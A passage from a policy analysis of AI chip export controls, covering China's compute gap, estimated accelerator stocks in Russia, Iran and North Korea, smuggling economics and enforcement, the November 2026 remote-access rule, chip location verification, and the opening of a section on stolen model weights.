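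The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Beijing's plans from before 2022 show that it already wanted domestic chips, but private companies were still choosing Nvidia's. The critics are probably right that the controls changed what those companies did. Huawei needed demanding customers more than another government plan, so the effect on software may last longest.

But extra demand does little for Huawei in the short run, because it can already sell every chip it makes, and memory and manufacturing equipment limit its output. Higher revenue may pay for more factories later. In the meantime, Chinese developers have to manage with fewer and worse chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that they often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main stage of training large models. One exception is Z.ai's GLM-Image, an image generator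 that the company says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

### Separating the controls from everything else

A rough calculation shows why the gap between models doesn't measure the controls' effect. If leading developers' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, matching the growth of the world's stock, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year (an assumption), effective compute grows about 7.5-fold a year. A developer with a compute disadvantage of *R* is then log(*R*)/log(7.5) years behind, or about 14 months for a tenfold disadvantage.

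The measured lag of three to eight months corresponds to a disadvantage of only 1.7 to 4 times. If the assumptions are about right, something has made up for much of the missing compute. The obvious candidates are distillation, copied methods and good engineers, though benchmarks that overstate the models' abilities probably contribute too. A developer that lost half its chips could keep the same measured lag by distilling more, and losing researchers could increase the lag even if its chip supply didn't change.

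On the same assumptions, a control that halved a developer's compute would set its models back by about four months, and one that cut it to a third would set them back by six or seven. Halving compute would put the developer nine months behind in compute, but the delay to its models is shorter because methods improve in the meantime. The estimates for models are probably upper estimates for developers that can learn from the leaders' models.

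Some American developers also trail the frontier. The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind, nearly twice the lag of Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon can buy any Nvidia chip it wants, so a developer can be six months behind without being subject to export controls. Amazon's strategy is different from Moonshot's, however, so the comparison doesn't prove that the controls haven't slowed Moonshot.

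The effect of the controls on each Chinese developer depends partly on what it would have bought without them. A start-up that has run out of money loses little when the law forbids a purchase it couldn't afford, whereas ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for far more chips than they can get. Developers' budgets, unfilled orders and training runs would show the effect of the controls more directly than their benchmark scores do.

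The H200 shipments are close to an experiment. If the Chinese internet companies that have received the chips start training larger models and improve faster than developers that received none, the chip shortage was holding them back. Beijing didn't choose the recipients at random, so researchers would also have to compare each company with its own earlier progress.

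## What can Russia, Iran and North Korea obtain?

Russia probably has around 10,000 H100e, less than one percent of what China can access. Iran may have hundreds or a few thousand and North Korea tens or hundreds, but no public count of either country's accelerators has come to light. But all three states are good at getting foreign technology despite sanctions. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary chips and other weapons parts, which are much easier to obtain than accelerators.

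### Missile parts and AI chips

Ukraine's anti-corruption agency has counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American in origin (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Some were found in Kh-101 cruise missiles. The typical part is something like a microcontroller, which is also used in cars and household appliances. Manufacturers sell nearly a trillion chips a year, and AI processors are a small percentage of them. A distributor who sells a few thousand microcontrollers has little reason to wonder where they will go. Congress conceded in 2018 that one country's controls on widely available goods "generally are less effective".

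Suppose a country builds 1,000 missiles a year, and each needs 100 foreign chips that normally cost $20 apiece (these figures are invented). A year's supply is 100,000 chips, which would cost $2 million and fit in a van. If smugglers charge four times the normal price, each missile costs $6,000 more. For a $1 million missile, that is a 0.6% increase, which is too small to matter to a government at war.

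A competitive AI programme needs tens of thousands of accelerators. Twenty thousand H100s cost about $680 million at their release price and fill 2,500 servers, and the chips alone draw about 14 megawatts. At four times that price, they would cost $2.7 billion. A handful of companies make the servers, each server has a serial number, and the buyer needs a data centre to house them. Smugglers have moved more chips than this into China, but they needed billions of dollars and front companies that could pass for cloud providers.

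### Russia's chip imports since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others restricted 50 types of goods that Russian weapons makers need most, from integrated circuits to computer-controlled machine tools. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study for the KSE Institute in Kyiv, found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half and has not returned to its pre-war level.

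Russian customs records, however, show that imports of the most critical integrated circuits rose above their usual prewar level. According to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, these imports had usually been worth $50–150 million a month before the war. They reached almost $300 million in December 2022, settled at about $200 million a month in 2023, and approached $300 million again that December.

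The two studies cover different goods and use different records. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so Risinger and Hilgenstock rely on what other countries report selling to it. Exporters who fear sanctions have a reason to hide those sales. Risinger and Hilgenstock think their data cover 97–98% of Russia's imports, although the United Arab Emirates reports nothing and Hong Kong reports only part of its trade. The recovery in Russia's chip imports is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller in number of chips than in dollars because some of the extra money went on higher prices.

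China has replaced most of the lost suppliers. Its share of Russia's imports of the 50 restricted types rose from 25–30% before the war to 75–85%. Russia's semiconductor imports from China rose from $200 million in 2021 to well over $500 million in 2022 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Many of these chips were American products that traders had resold. A customs count in Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2023) found more than $740 million in large shipments of leading US manufacturers' chips in 2022, and $570 million in large chip shipments from Hong Kong and mainland China. In the first half of 2023, Hong Kong handled about $528 million of microelectronics for Russian companies, according to C4ADS.

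Other routes are harder to measure. Reuters traced $2.6 billion of computer components and other electronics that reached Russia between April and October 2022 through Hong Kong, Turkey and Estonia, an EU member (reported in The Moscow Times, 2024). Turkey and the Emirates import so many of these goods for their own use that Risinger and Hilgenstock could not attribute any increase to evasion. They found little sign of large-scale diversion in Central Asia. Kazakhstan was the most common suspected route, especially for network equipment from Sweden, the United States and Latvia.

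By 2025, Russia was paying China about four times as much for the restricted goods as China's other customers paid. But across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war. Both results can be right because they make different comparisons. Russia may also buy better versions of some goods than China's other customers do, which would look like a premium in the statistics. Even a fourfold price would matter little for missile parts, as the invented example shows.

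### Russia's accelerators

Before the invasion, the internet company Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sberbank could buy accelerators openly. By late 2021, four of their clusters ranked among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and together held about 4,600 A100s, or roughly 1,400 H100e.

The largest reported diversion since then went through India. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian drug company, had exported 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August that year for about $300 million. That is about $270,000 a server, roughly the price of eight H100s. If each server held eight accelerators, the shipments would have contained nearly 8,900.

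In December 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle published a study of customs data which found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the invasion, mostly goods under sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. More than 300 companies from the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and elsewhere had supplied them, most making only one delivery. The US or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of these suppliers, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн*.

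Much of this trade has little to do with training AI models. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that Jetsons, small computers for robots and drones, have turned up in the wreckage of weapons. The entire $108 million would have bought only about 2,200 H100s at $50,000 each. Yle's $108 million total is barely a third of the value of the Indian shipments, perhaps because a count of Nvidia products misses servers sold under Dell's name.

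The YouTube channel Gamers Nexus also alleges that traders used shell companies to send H100s and H200s to Russia through China. RBC-Ukraine's summary of the allegation gives no quantities.

Good accelerators seem to be scarce in Russia. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026), Russian companies' use of cloud accelerators grew by 507% in the year to the first half of 2026, but the most common Nvidia chip among surveyed companies was the A4000, a graphics card for office workstations.

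Electricity provides a rough check on accelerator counts. *30 Billion for Clouds* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that Cloud.ru, a large Russian cloud provider formerly part of Sberbank's group, leases 56.1 megawatts of data-centre capacity. At about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including cooling and the rest of the server, that could power about 37,000 accelerators. But a general cloud company uses most of its electricity for ordinary servers. If a tenth went to accelerators, Cloud.ru would have about 3,700.

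No published total exists to compare these figures with, so the following is only an order-of-magnitude estimate:

- **Low, about 5,000 H100e:** the pre-war clusters, a third of the reported Indian shipments, and a few hundred accelerators from the purchases Yle found.
- **Central, about 11,000:** the pre-war clusters, all of the Indian shipments, and about 700 accelerators from Yle's purchases.
- **High, about 40,000:** the pre-war clusters, 2,200 accelerators from Yle's purchases, and four times the Indian shipments. This assumes that reporters have found a quarter of the server trade, the rate that Epoch AI uses for smuggling into China.

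Russia cannot make up the difference with domestic production. Its most advanced planned production line would reach 65-nanometre chips by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading edge, according to *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* (Tom's Hardware). Russian firms designed their own server processors, but TSMC made them. After the invasion, more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan (*Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*, The Russia Program).

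A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's would take about 40 days on 1,400 H100e in one place. By that arithmetic, the Russia Program goes too far when it concludes that Russian companies can adapt existing models but can't train large ones from scratch. As in China, the chip shortage probably hurts experiments more than final runs. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September 2026 that developers who can run many experiments in parallel are winning (Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*).

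Gref put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones and said Chinese companies were not short of capacity, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). Chinese developers would disagree, but they are well supplied compared with Sberbank. Some leading Russian models, including ones from Yandex and Sberbank, are reportedly Chinese models with extra training. A developer that starts from the latest Chinese release will never appear far behind, so the six-month gap is a poor measure of what Russia could do alone.

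### Iran's GPU farm

Iran's government says it has bought accelerators but hasn't said which ones or how many, so its planned national "GPU farm" could contain fifty chips or five thousand. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, told reporters that Iran had bought the equipment for the farm and would have it running by late September, possibly with a slight delay (Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*). Data Center Dynamics points out that Iran has smuggled in computers for years, both for the government and for mining Bitcoin, so the claim is believable.

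Alireza Karami, an expert on industrial AI, told The National (2025) that Iranian models are "impressive but small in scale" and that developers rely on "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions". Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* also describes severe economic and technical limits on the country's AI programme.

Iran's arms industry got much of its foreign equipment as re-exports through the Emirates. CSIS's *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution* predicts that this route is unlikely to last after the American and Israeli strikes of 2026, and that Iran will turn to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. The forecast is about dual-use goods. Accelerators could travel the same way, but no such shipment has been documented.

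A rough range for Iran depends on assumptions about the size and frequency of shipments. The small diversions to China that C4ADS traced were worth, on average, about as much as eight H100s. If Iran received one shipment of that size every three months for three years, it would have about 100 H100e. Ten shipments a month would give it nearly 3,000. The true figure is probably within that range, but there is too little evidence to give a central estimate.

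### North Korea's gaming cards

The best evidence on North Korea comes from its scientists' papers. A report by INSS, a South Korean think tank, found that researchers at the country's Academy of Sciences and at a university in Pyongyang had used Nvidia gaming cards in recent AI studies. Particle News gives the model as the RTX 2700, which doesn't exist, so the cards were probably RTX 2070s, from 2018. That model runs 8-bit arithmetic at roughly a twentieth of an H100's speed.

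The researchers worked on recognising faces, tracking several moving objects at once and synthesising voices with little computing power. The think tank worries that North Korea could use such techniques for deepfakes and for stealing cryptocurrency. The concern is reasonable because neither requires a frontier model. North Korea may have more hardware than published papers suggest, since its hackers and weapons designers don't report theirs in journals.

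North Korea directs its own procurement much as the Soviet Union did. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, some of its embassies have "science and technology attachés" who collect scientific articles and buy goods through procurement networks. They look for items such as satellite components and special paint for submarines. RAND's *North Korea’s Black Knights and Dark Networks* found that authorities had left many important parts of these networks unsanctioned. A state that can equip a missile programme this way could surely import a few dozen AI servers.

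North Korea might not need to import any chips. The website 38 North has warned that the country could use shell companies to rent computing power from commercial clouds, Data Center Dynamics reported. 38 North did not accuse any provider of dealing with North Korea. Renting a single eight-H100 server would be like acquiring 160 of those gaming cards.

The hardware inside the country plausibly amounts to 10 to 500 H100e. Two hundred gaming cards would provide 10 H100e, and about 60 smuggled servers would provide 500. This range is more of a guess than the estimate for Russia, because no public source has identified even one modern accelerator in the country.

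### What these stocks could do

The table compares the three estimates with the roughly three million H100e that China could reach at the end of 2025. The last two columns show how long each state would need to repeat two training runs from 2025, under the generous assumption that it could put all its chips in one place and run them at 40% of their theoretical speed.

| State | Estimated stock (H100e) | Relative to China's | A run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | A run the size of GPT-5 |
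|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,000–40,000 | 0.2–1.3% | 1–11 days | 3 weeks to 6 months |
| Iran | 100–3,000 | 0.003–0.1% | 18 days to 18 months | 10 months to 26 years |
| North Korea | 10–500 | Under 0.02% | 4 months to 15 years | 5 to 260 years |

Russia could train a model of modest size by 2025 standards, but it would have to take chips from many owners to attempt anything like GPT-5. Iran and North Korea could not realistically train a leading model. Running a leading model takes far less hardware than training one. Sixteen H100s can hold a trillion-weight model in memory at one byte per weight, so all three states could probably run one for a small number of users.

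### Would China supply them?

China could greatly increase Russia's computing power by sending it 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), which would roughly double Russia's stock and take only 0.3% of China's. A few hundred would make a similar difference to North Korea.

During President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said publicly that he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware, he most likely wanted Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, of which ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. Sberbank would have to wait behind much larger Chinese customers unless Beijing told Huawei to favour it. The leaders' joint declaration called for closer cooperation on AI but did not settle whether Russia would get any chips.

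Some Chinese accelerators have reached Russia. Rubytech, a Russian company, tested Russian language models on Chinese chips in August 2026, according to CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026), and Cloud.ru was testing Chinese servers for a planned data centre. Companies run such tests before they buy in quantity, so the tests suggest that large deliveries had not yet begun.

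Fear of American sanctions also holds some Chinese firms back. After TSMC stopped making Russia's processors, Russia explored having the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong make them, but The Russia Program reports that they were unwilling to risk sanctions. Huawei might be more willing, since the United States already restricts it heavily. Small traders in Hong Kong clearly accept the risk, but they have mostly sold Russia ordinary chips.

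Renting accelerators remotely would let Russia, Iran and North Korea avoid customs checks and the cost of building data centres. There is no public evidence that Chinese companies have rented accelerators to them, but rentals do not appear in trade records, so small deals could easily go unnoticed.

China's clearest contribution so far is software. Russian businesses are rapidly adopting Chinese models because they are cheap and can run on servers inside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its own language models on Alibaba's Qwen and says that starting from an existing model costs up to 90% less than training one from scratch. Iran and North Korea can download the same Chinese models.

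## Can enforcement reduce the leakage?

In 2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million to run and enforce American export controls on goods of every kind. According to CNAS, BIS's annual enforcement budget was about $55 million, while smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026), an opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, puts federal spending on policing export controls at $122 million for 2025. This higher figure probably includes more agencies or activities.

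The US government spends little on enforcement compared with the value of the smuggled chips. If smugglers brought 280,000 chips into China in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, and sold them for $50,000 each, buyers paid $14 billion. That is more than a hundred times what the government spent on stopping all illegal exports. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's budget to $313 million for 2026, which would still be about 2% of what buyers paid.

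Burnham also complains of a shortage of agents, but a few officers can achieve a lot if they inspect well. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who switches on five at random has a 97% chance of finding at least one dummy. If only a tenth are dummies, switching on 22 gives a 90% chance. The officers who visited the Supermicro customer's warehouse in December 2025 could have done this in an afternoon, though someone would still have had to choose the right warehouse.

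A person who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. CNAS calculates that several cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million, more than BIS's annual budget. But the government can only collect from people and companies within its reach, and a front company usually has few assets left by the time investigators find it.

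### What a smuggler can expect to earn

A smuggler's expected gain on each chip is roughly

(1 − *s*) × *P* − *C* − *p* × *F*

where *P* is the price in China, *C* is what the smuggler paid, *s* is the share of shipments that officials seize, *F* is the fine per chip and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. In 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000 and sold for $50,000 in China. In October 2026 an H200 in a smuggled server sold for about $110,000. The table assumes that it cost $40,000, and that the fine is twice the purchase price.

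| Expected gain per chip | H100, 2024 | H200, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No seizures or fines | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| 5% seized, 5% chance of a fine | $14,500 | $60,500 |
| 5% seized, 25% chance of a fine | $2,500 | $44,500 |
| Chance of a fine that wipes out the profit, with 5% seized | 29% | 81% |

The third row is what a smuggler would face if authorities discovered a quarter of the trade, as Epoch AI assumes, and collected the full fine every time. That would nearly have ended the trade in 2024, but at the 2026 price it would still leave a gain of more than 100% on the purchase price. When enforcement makes chips scarcer, it also makes each successful shipment more profitable. (The smuggler has to share these gains with brokers, shippers and resellers, so nobody earns the whole amount.)

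The formula leaves out prison, which frightens people more than a fine on a shell company does. The risk also grows with each shipment. If each one has a 2% chance of exposing the scheme, a smuggler who sends 50 has a 64% chance of getting caught. A manager at an American server maker can't ignore this risk the way a reseller in Shenzhen can. Prosecuting insiders, as prosecutors in New York and Taiwan are doing, therefore probably deters more smuggling than fining front companies.

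Rewards for informers could raise the chance of detection cheaply. CNAS recommends a programme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, or $20–60 million on a $200 million penalty. A scheme that needs a warehouse full of dummy servers involves many people who could report it, and an informer exposed Toshiba Machine's sale to the Soviets. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in April 2025 to create such a programme for export controls.

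### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its largest recent change in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", so it applied at once, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the BIS press release. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order required agencies to change the term, and its "SI semiconductors" are ordinary accelerators.

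Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS can therefore examine an order before the servers leave, instead of relying on the supplier to identify the buyer. Under this rule, Megaspeed would have had to apply for a licence, and a licensing officer might have asked how a company with $5.7 million in cash and no customers planned to use thousands of accelerators.

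Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, as long as the supplier reports the sales. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption means American cloud companies don't have to wait for licences, but it also gives smugglers a reason to set up front companies in the United States. McGuire points out that a Chinese-owned firm such as Aivres can still buy accelerators inside the United States. It would now need a licence to send them to a foreign-owned company in Singapore, but not necessarily to one in a country outside the list.

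The second main provision concerns remote access. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Iran or North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many H100s would need about ten weeks to complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's.

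BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. Those 7,000 chips would be useful for experiments and serving customers, but they could not easily train one large model together.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may benefit a good deal. The exemption is also hard to enforce, because an accelerator that ranks videos can train a language model too, and a supplier can't easily tell from outside how it is being used.

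A data centre's owner also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or they "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case, without presuming that it will refuse them, so the provision's effect depends heavily on how the administration uses it.

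The 90-day deadline may also face a legal challenge. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental. That works well for chips a data centre has yet to buy, but for chips already installed, BIS's main leverage is the threat of refusing future sales. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre projects contestable. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access itself. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

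The last substantial provision is about chip foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled accelerator unless they could show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based in a country to which exports need a licence. BIS wants to prevent another case like Sophgo's. McGuire says the presumption was not being fully enforced before. The provision could matter more than its technical wording suggests, because Huawei may have relied heavily on TSMC's dies.

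### Three measures in the defence bill

By 5 December 2026, Congress was close to passing three more measures. Their supporters wanted to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | Main provisions | Source of compute affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and targets remote access | Legal imports and remote access |
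| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggled chips |
| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and gives allies 150 days to adopt similar controls | Domestic production |

By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His approval was the last the measures needed to go into the final text, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on that text, and the president had to sign it. McGuire expects this to happen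 by the end of the year.

Congress will probably pass the new measures, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, persuaded it to drop a similar chip bill from the defence package. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, now says he supports the bill that the company once fought. Other critics want the new measures removed. Todd Tiahrt, a columnist, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that they would damage the American chip industry.

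The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, because the administration already forbids Blackwell sales to China, but it would stop a president from relaxing that ban as Trump did with the H200. The MATCH Act could do more in the long run, since Chinese factories can use a chipmaking machine for many years. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, the most advanced machines that Chinese factories still buy. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but could still do so.

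Only the Chip Security Act deals directly with smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators. The department could choose location tracking or something much weaker, such as periodic audits. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random, since a buyer who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case support the point, as do reports that DeepSeek's suppliers waited for an inspection to finish before dismantling their servers.

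### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, say Singapore, sends a random number to the accelerator. The accelerator signs it with a secret key stored in the chip and sends it back, and the computer times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways.

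A chip in Johor could reply to a trusted computer in Singapore, just across the border, in a millisecond or two. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. With several trusted computers in different places, the verifier can narrow down the chip's location. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to identify a building, but usually enough to tell Malaysia from China.

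A fast, correctly signed reply is therefore good evidence that a chip was outside China at that moment. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because the chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off or behind a firewall. A Chinese owner would disconnect the chip, and it would keep working. Officials can still use the system to identify buyers that can no longer account for their chips and visit them, and suppliers can refuse those buyers' next orders.

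False alarms could make the results hard to use. If a million accelerators checked in every day and 1% failed for innocent reasons (an invented figure), BIS would have 10,000 cases to explain each day. Officials would have to look for patterns, such as 500 chips from one customer that all stopped checking in during the same week.

Security is another objection. The secret key must stay inside the chip, because anyone who copied it could use a computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Software that reports to an outside party also gives hackers one more thing to attack, and some foreign buyers will dislike any channel between their data centres and an American company. A mechanism that only responds to timing checks carries less risk than one that could switch a chip off remotely. The messages cost almost nothing, but someone has to run the trusted computers, investigate failures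 and decide what to do about chips sold without the feature.

Nvidia already has software for tracking GPU locations, called Fleet Intelligence. It combines response times with server data and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also plans physical inspections, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

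These steps would have made Megaspeed's missing chips harder to hide. But Megaspeed alone imported more chips than the software covers today, and Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement. A requirement for neoclouds also would not cover front companies that pose as another kind of business.

### Does closing one route open another?

Closing a smuggling route achieves little if smugglers move to a different country or supplier. Buyers have switched suppliers before, as Megaspeed did when Nvidia stopped selling to it.

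The American restriction on the H20 in April 2025 is a useful test because it suddenly removed a large legal supply. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s to China, nearly all in the 15 months or so before the restriction. That is about 100,000 a month, or 15,000 H100e, so Chinese buyers lost around 45,000 H100e in the first three months of the restriction. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion of chips were smuggled over a three-month period, which is about 44,000 H100e.

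The match is probably a coincidence, not a sign that smuggled chips replaced the lost H20 sales. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024, when the H20 was legal, is about 40,000 H100e per quarter, so smugglers might have brought in nearly as much without the restriction. Buyers also wanted smuggled B200s for training, whereas the H20 was most useful for inference. The newspaper's 24,000 smuggled chips could not have replaced 300,000 H20s for inference.

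Smuggling grew in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. The arrival of Blackwell chips and the growth of schemes begun in 2023 contributed to this, and the H20 restriction may have too. The H20 episode therefore suggests that displacement was partial, as do the high grey-market prices of 2026.

The controls still reduce China's access to compute if smuggling replaces only part of what they remove. Suppose that the November rule removes half of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies used abroad at the end of 2025, and that extra smuggling replaces 30% of the loss. China would then have a net loss of 350,000 H100e, or about 11% of its total. Replacing that 30% would require smuggling an extra 150,000 H100e, nearly a third of what Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in all of 2025.

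It is too early to measure the rule's effect. By 5 December it had been in force for 16 days, existing data centres had more than two months left to apply for licences, and customs statistics take weeks to appear. A jump in server imports by countries that the rule leaves out would be an early sign that smuggling is shifting. It could shift to India, for example, because traders have already sent chips through there to China and Russia. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser, which should be quicker than writing a new rule. But smugglers can set up a company in a few weeks, so BIS would need to watch trade data closely to keep up.

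### The countries in the middle

Governments on the smuggling routes have mostly responded cautiously. Singapore said it does not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of companies, "especially data centers". Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about the effects.

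Some governments were already helping. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found unused server racks with missing accelerators. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia said it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported chips, and whether they had done so legally. A government may help only when its own laws have been broken, and a re-export can break American law without breaking Malaysia's.

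The November rule does not add Taiwan to the licence list, although Supermicro's servers went there first and Taiwanese factories build much of the world's AI hardware. Taiwan has done more than most to prosecute smugglers, as the August indictment shows, but one defendant in the Supermicro case is still at large there.

Critics worry that broad rules alienate the officials whose help Washington needs. A licence requirement for a whole country burdens every honest buyer in it. A Malaysian cloud company must now wait for a BIS licence, while an American competitor building nearby is exempt, so Malaysia could reasonably suspect that the rule is partly meant to help American business. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules. Singapore and Malaysia had no veto over this rule, unlike CoCom's members, who could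 veto the lists they enforced.

However, friendly cooperation did not stop Megaspeed from importing 136,000 chips, and Thailand responded to the new rule by promising more checks. These countries want American accelerators for their own data centres, and Huawei can't make enough to replace them, so they have good reason to stay on the list of trusted buyers. Much will depend on how quickly BIS handles the applications. If it approves honest buyers within weeks, their governments will have little to resent. If understaffing leaves those buyers waiting for months, the rule will hurt legitimate data centres more than smugglers, who can move their orders elsewhere.

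## What are stolen model weights worth to a state short of chips?

A state that cannot get enough accelerators to train a leading model could steal a finished one. The theft would spare the state the training run and much of the research, but it would still need accelerators to run the model. The value of the weights therefore depends on how many accelerators the state has, what it wants the model to do, and how good a model it could use without the theft.

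### Training and running a model on the same chips

For every token of text, a model multiplies a number by each active weight and adds the result to a running total. (The active weights are the ones it uses for that token, often a small part of the whole.) Running a model therefore takes about two operations per active weight. Training takes about four more, because the developer also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. This gives two standard approximations:

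training operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

inference operations = 2 × active weights × tokens processed

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100e and each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the H100's approximate speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It wants to carry out a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. At 35% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 35% of their theoretical speed, the run takes about 165 days. (In 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, it would take 72.)

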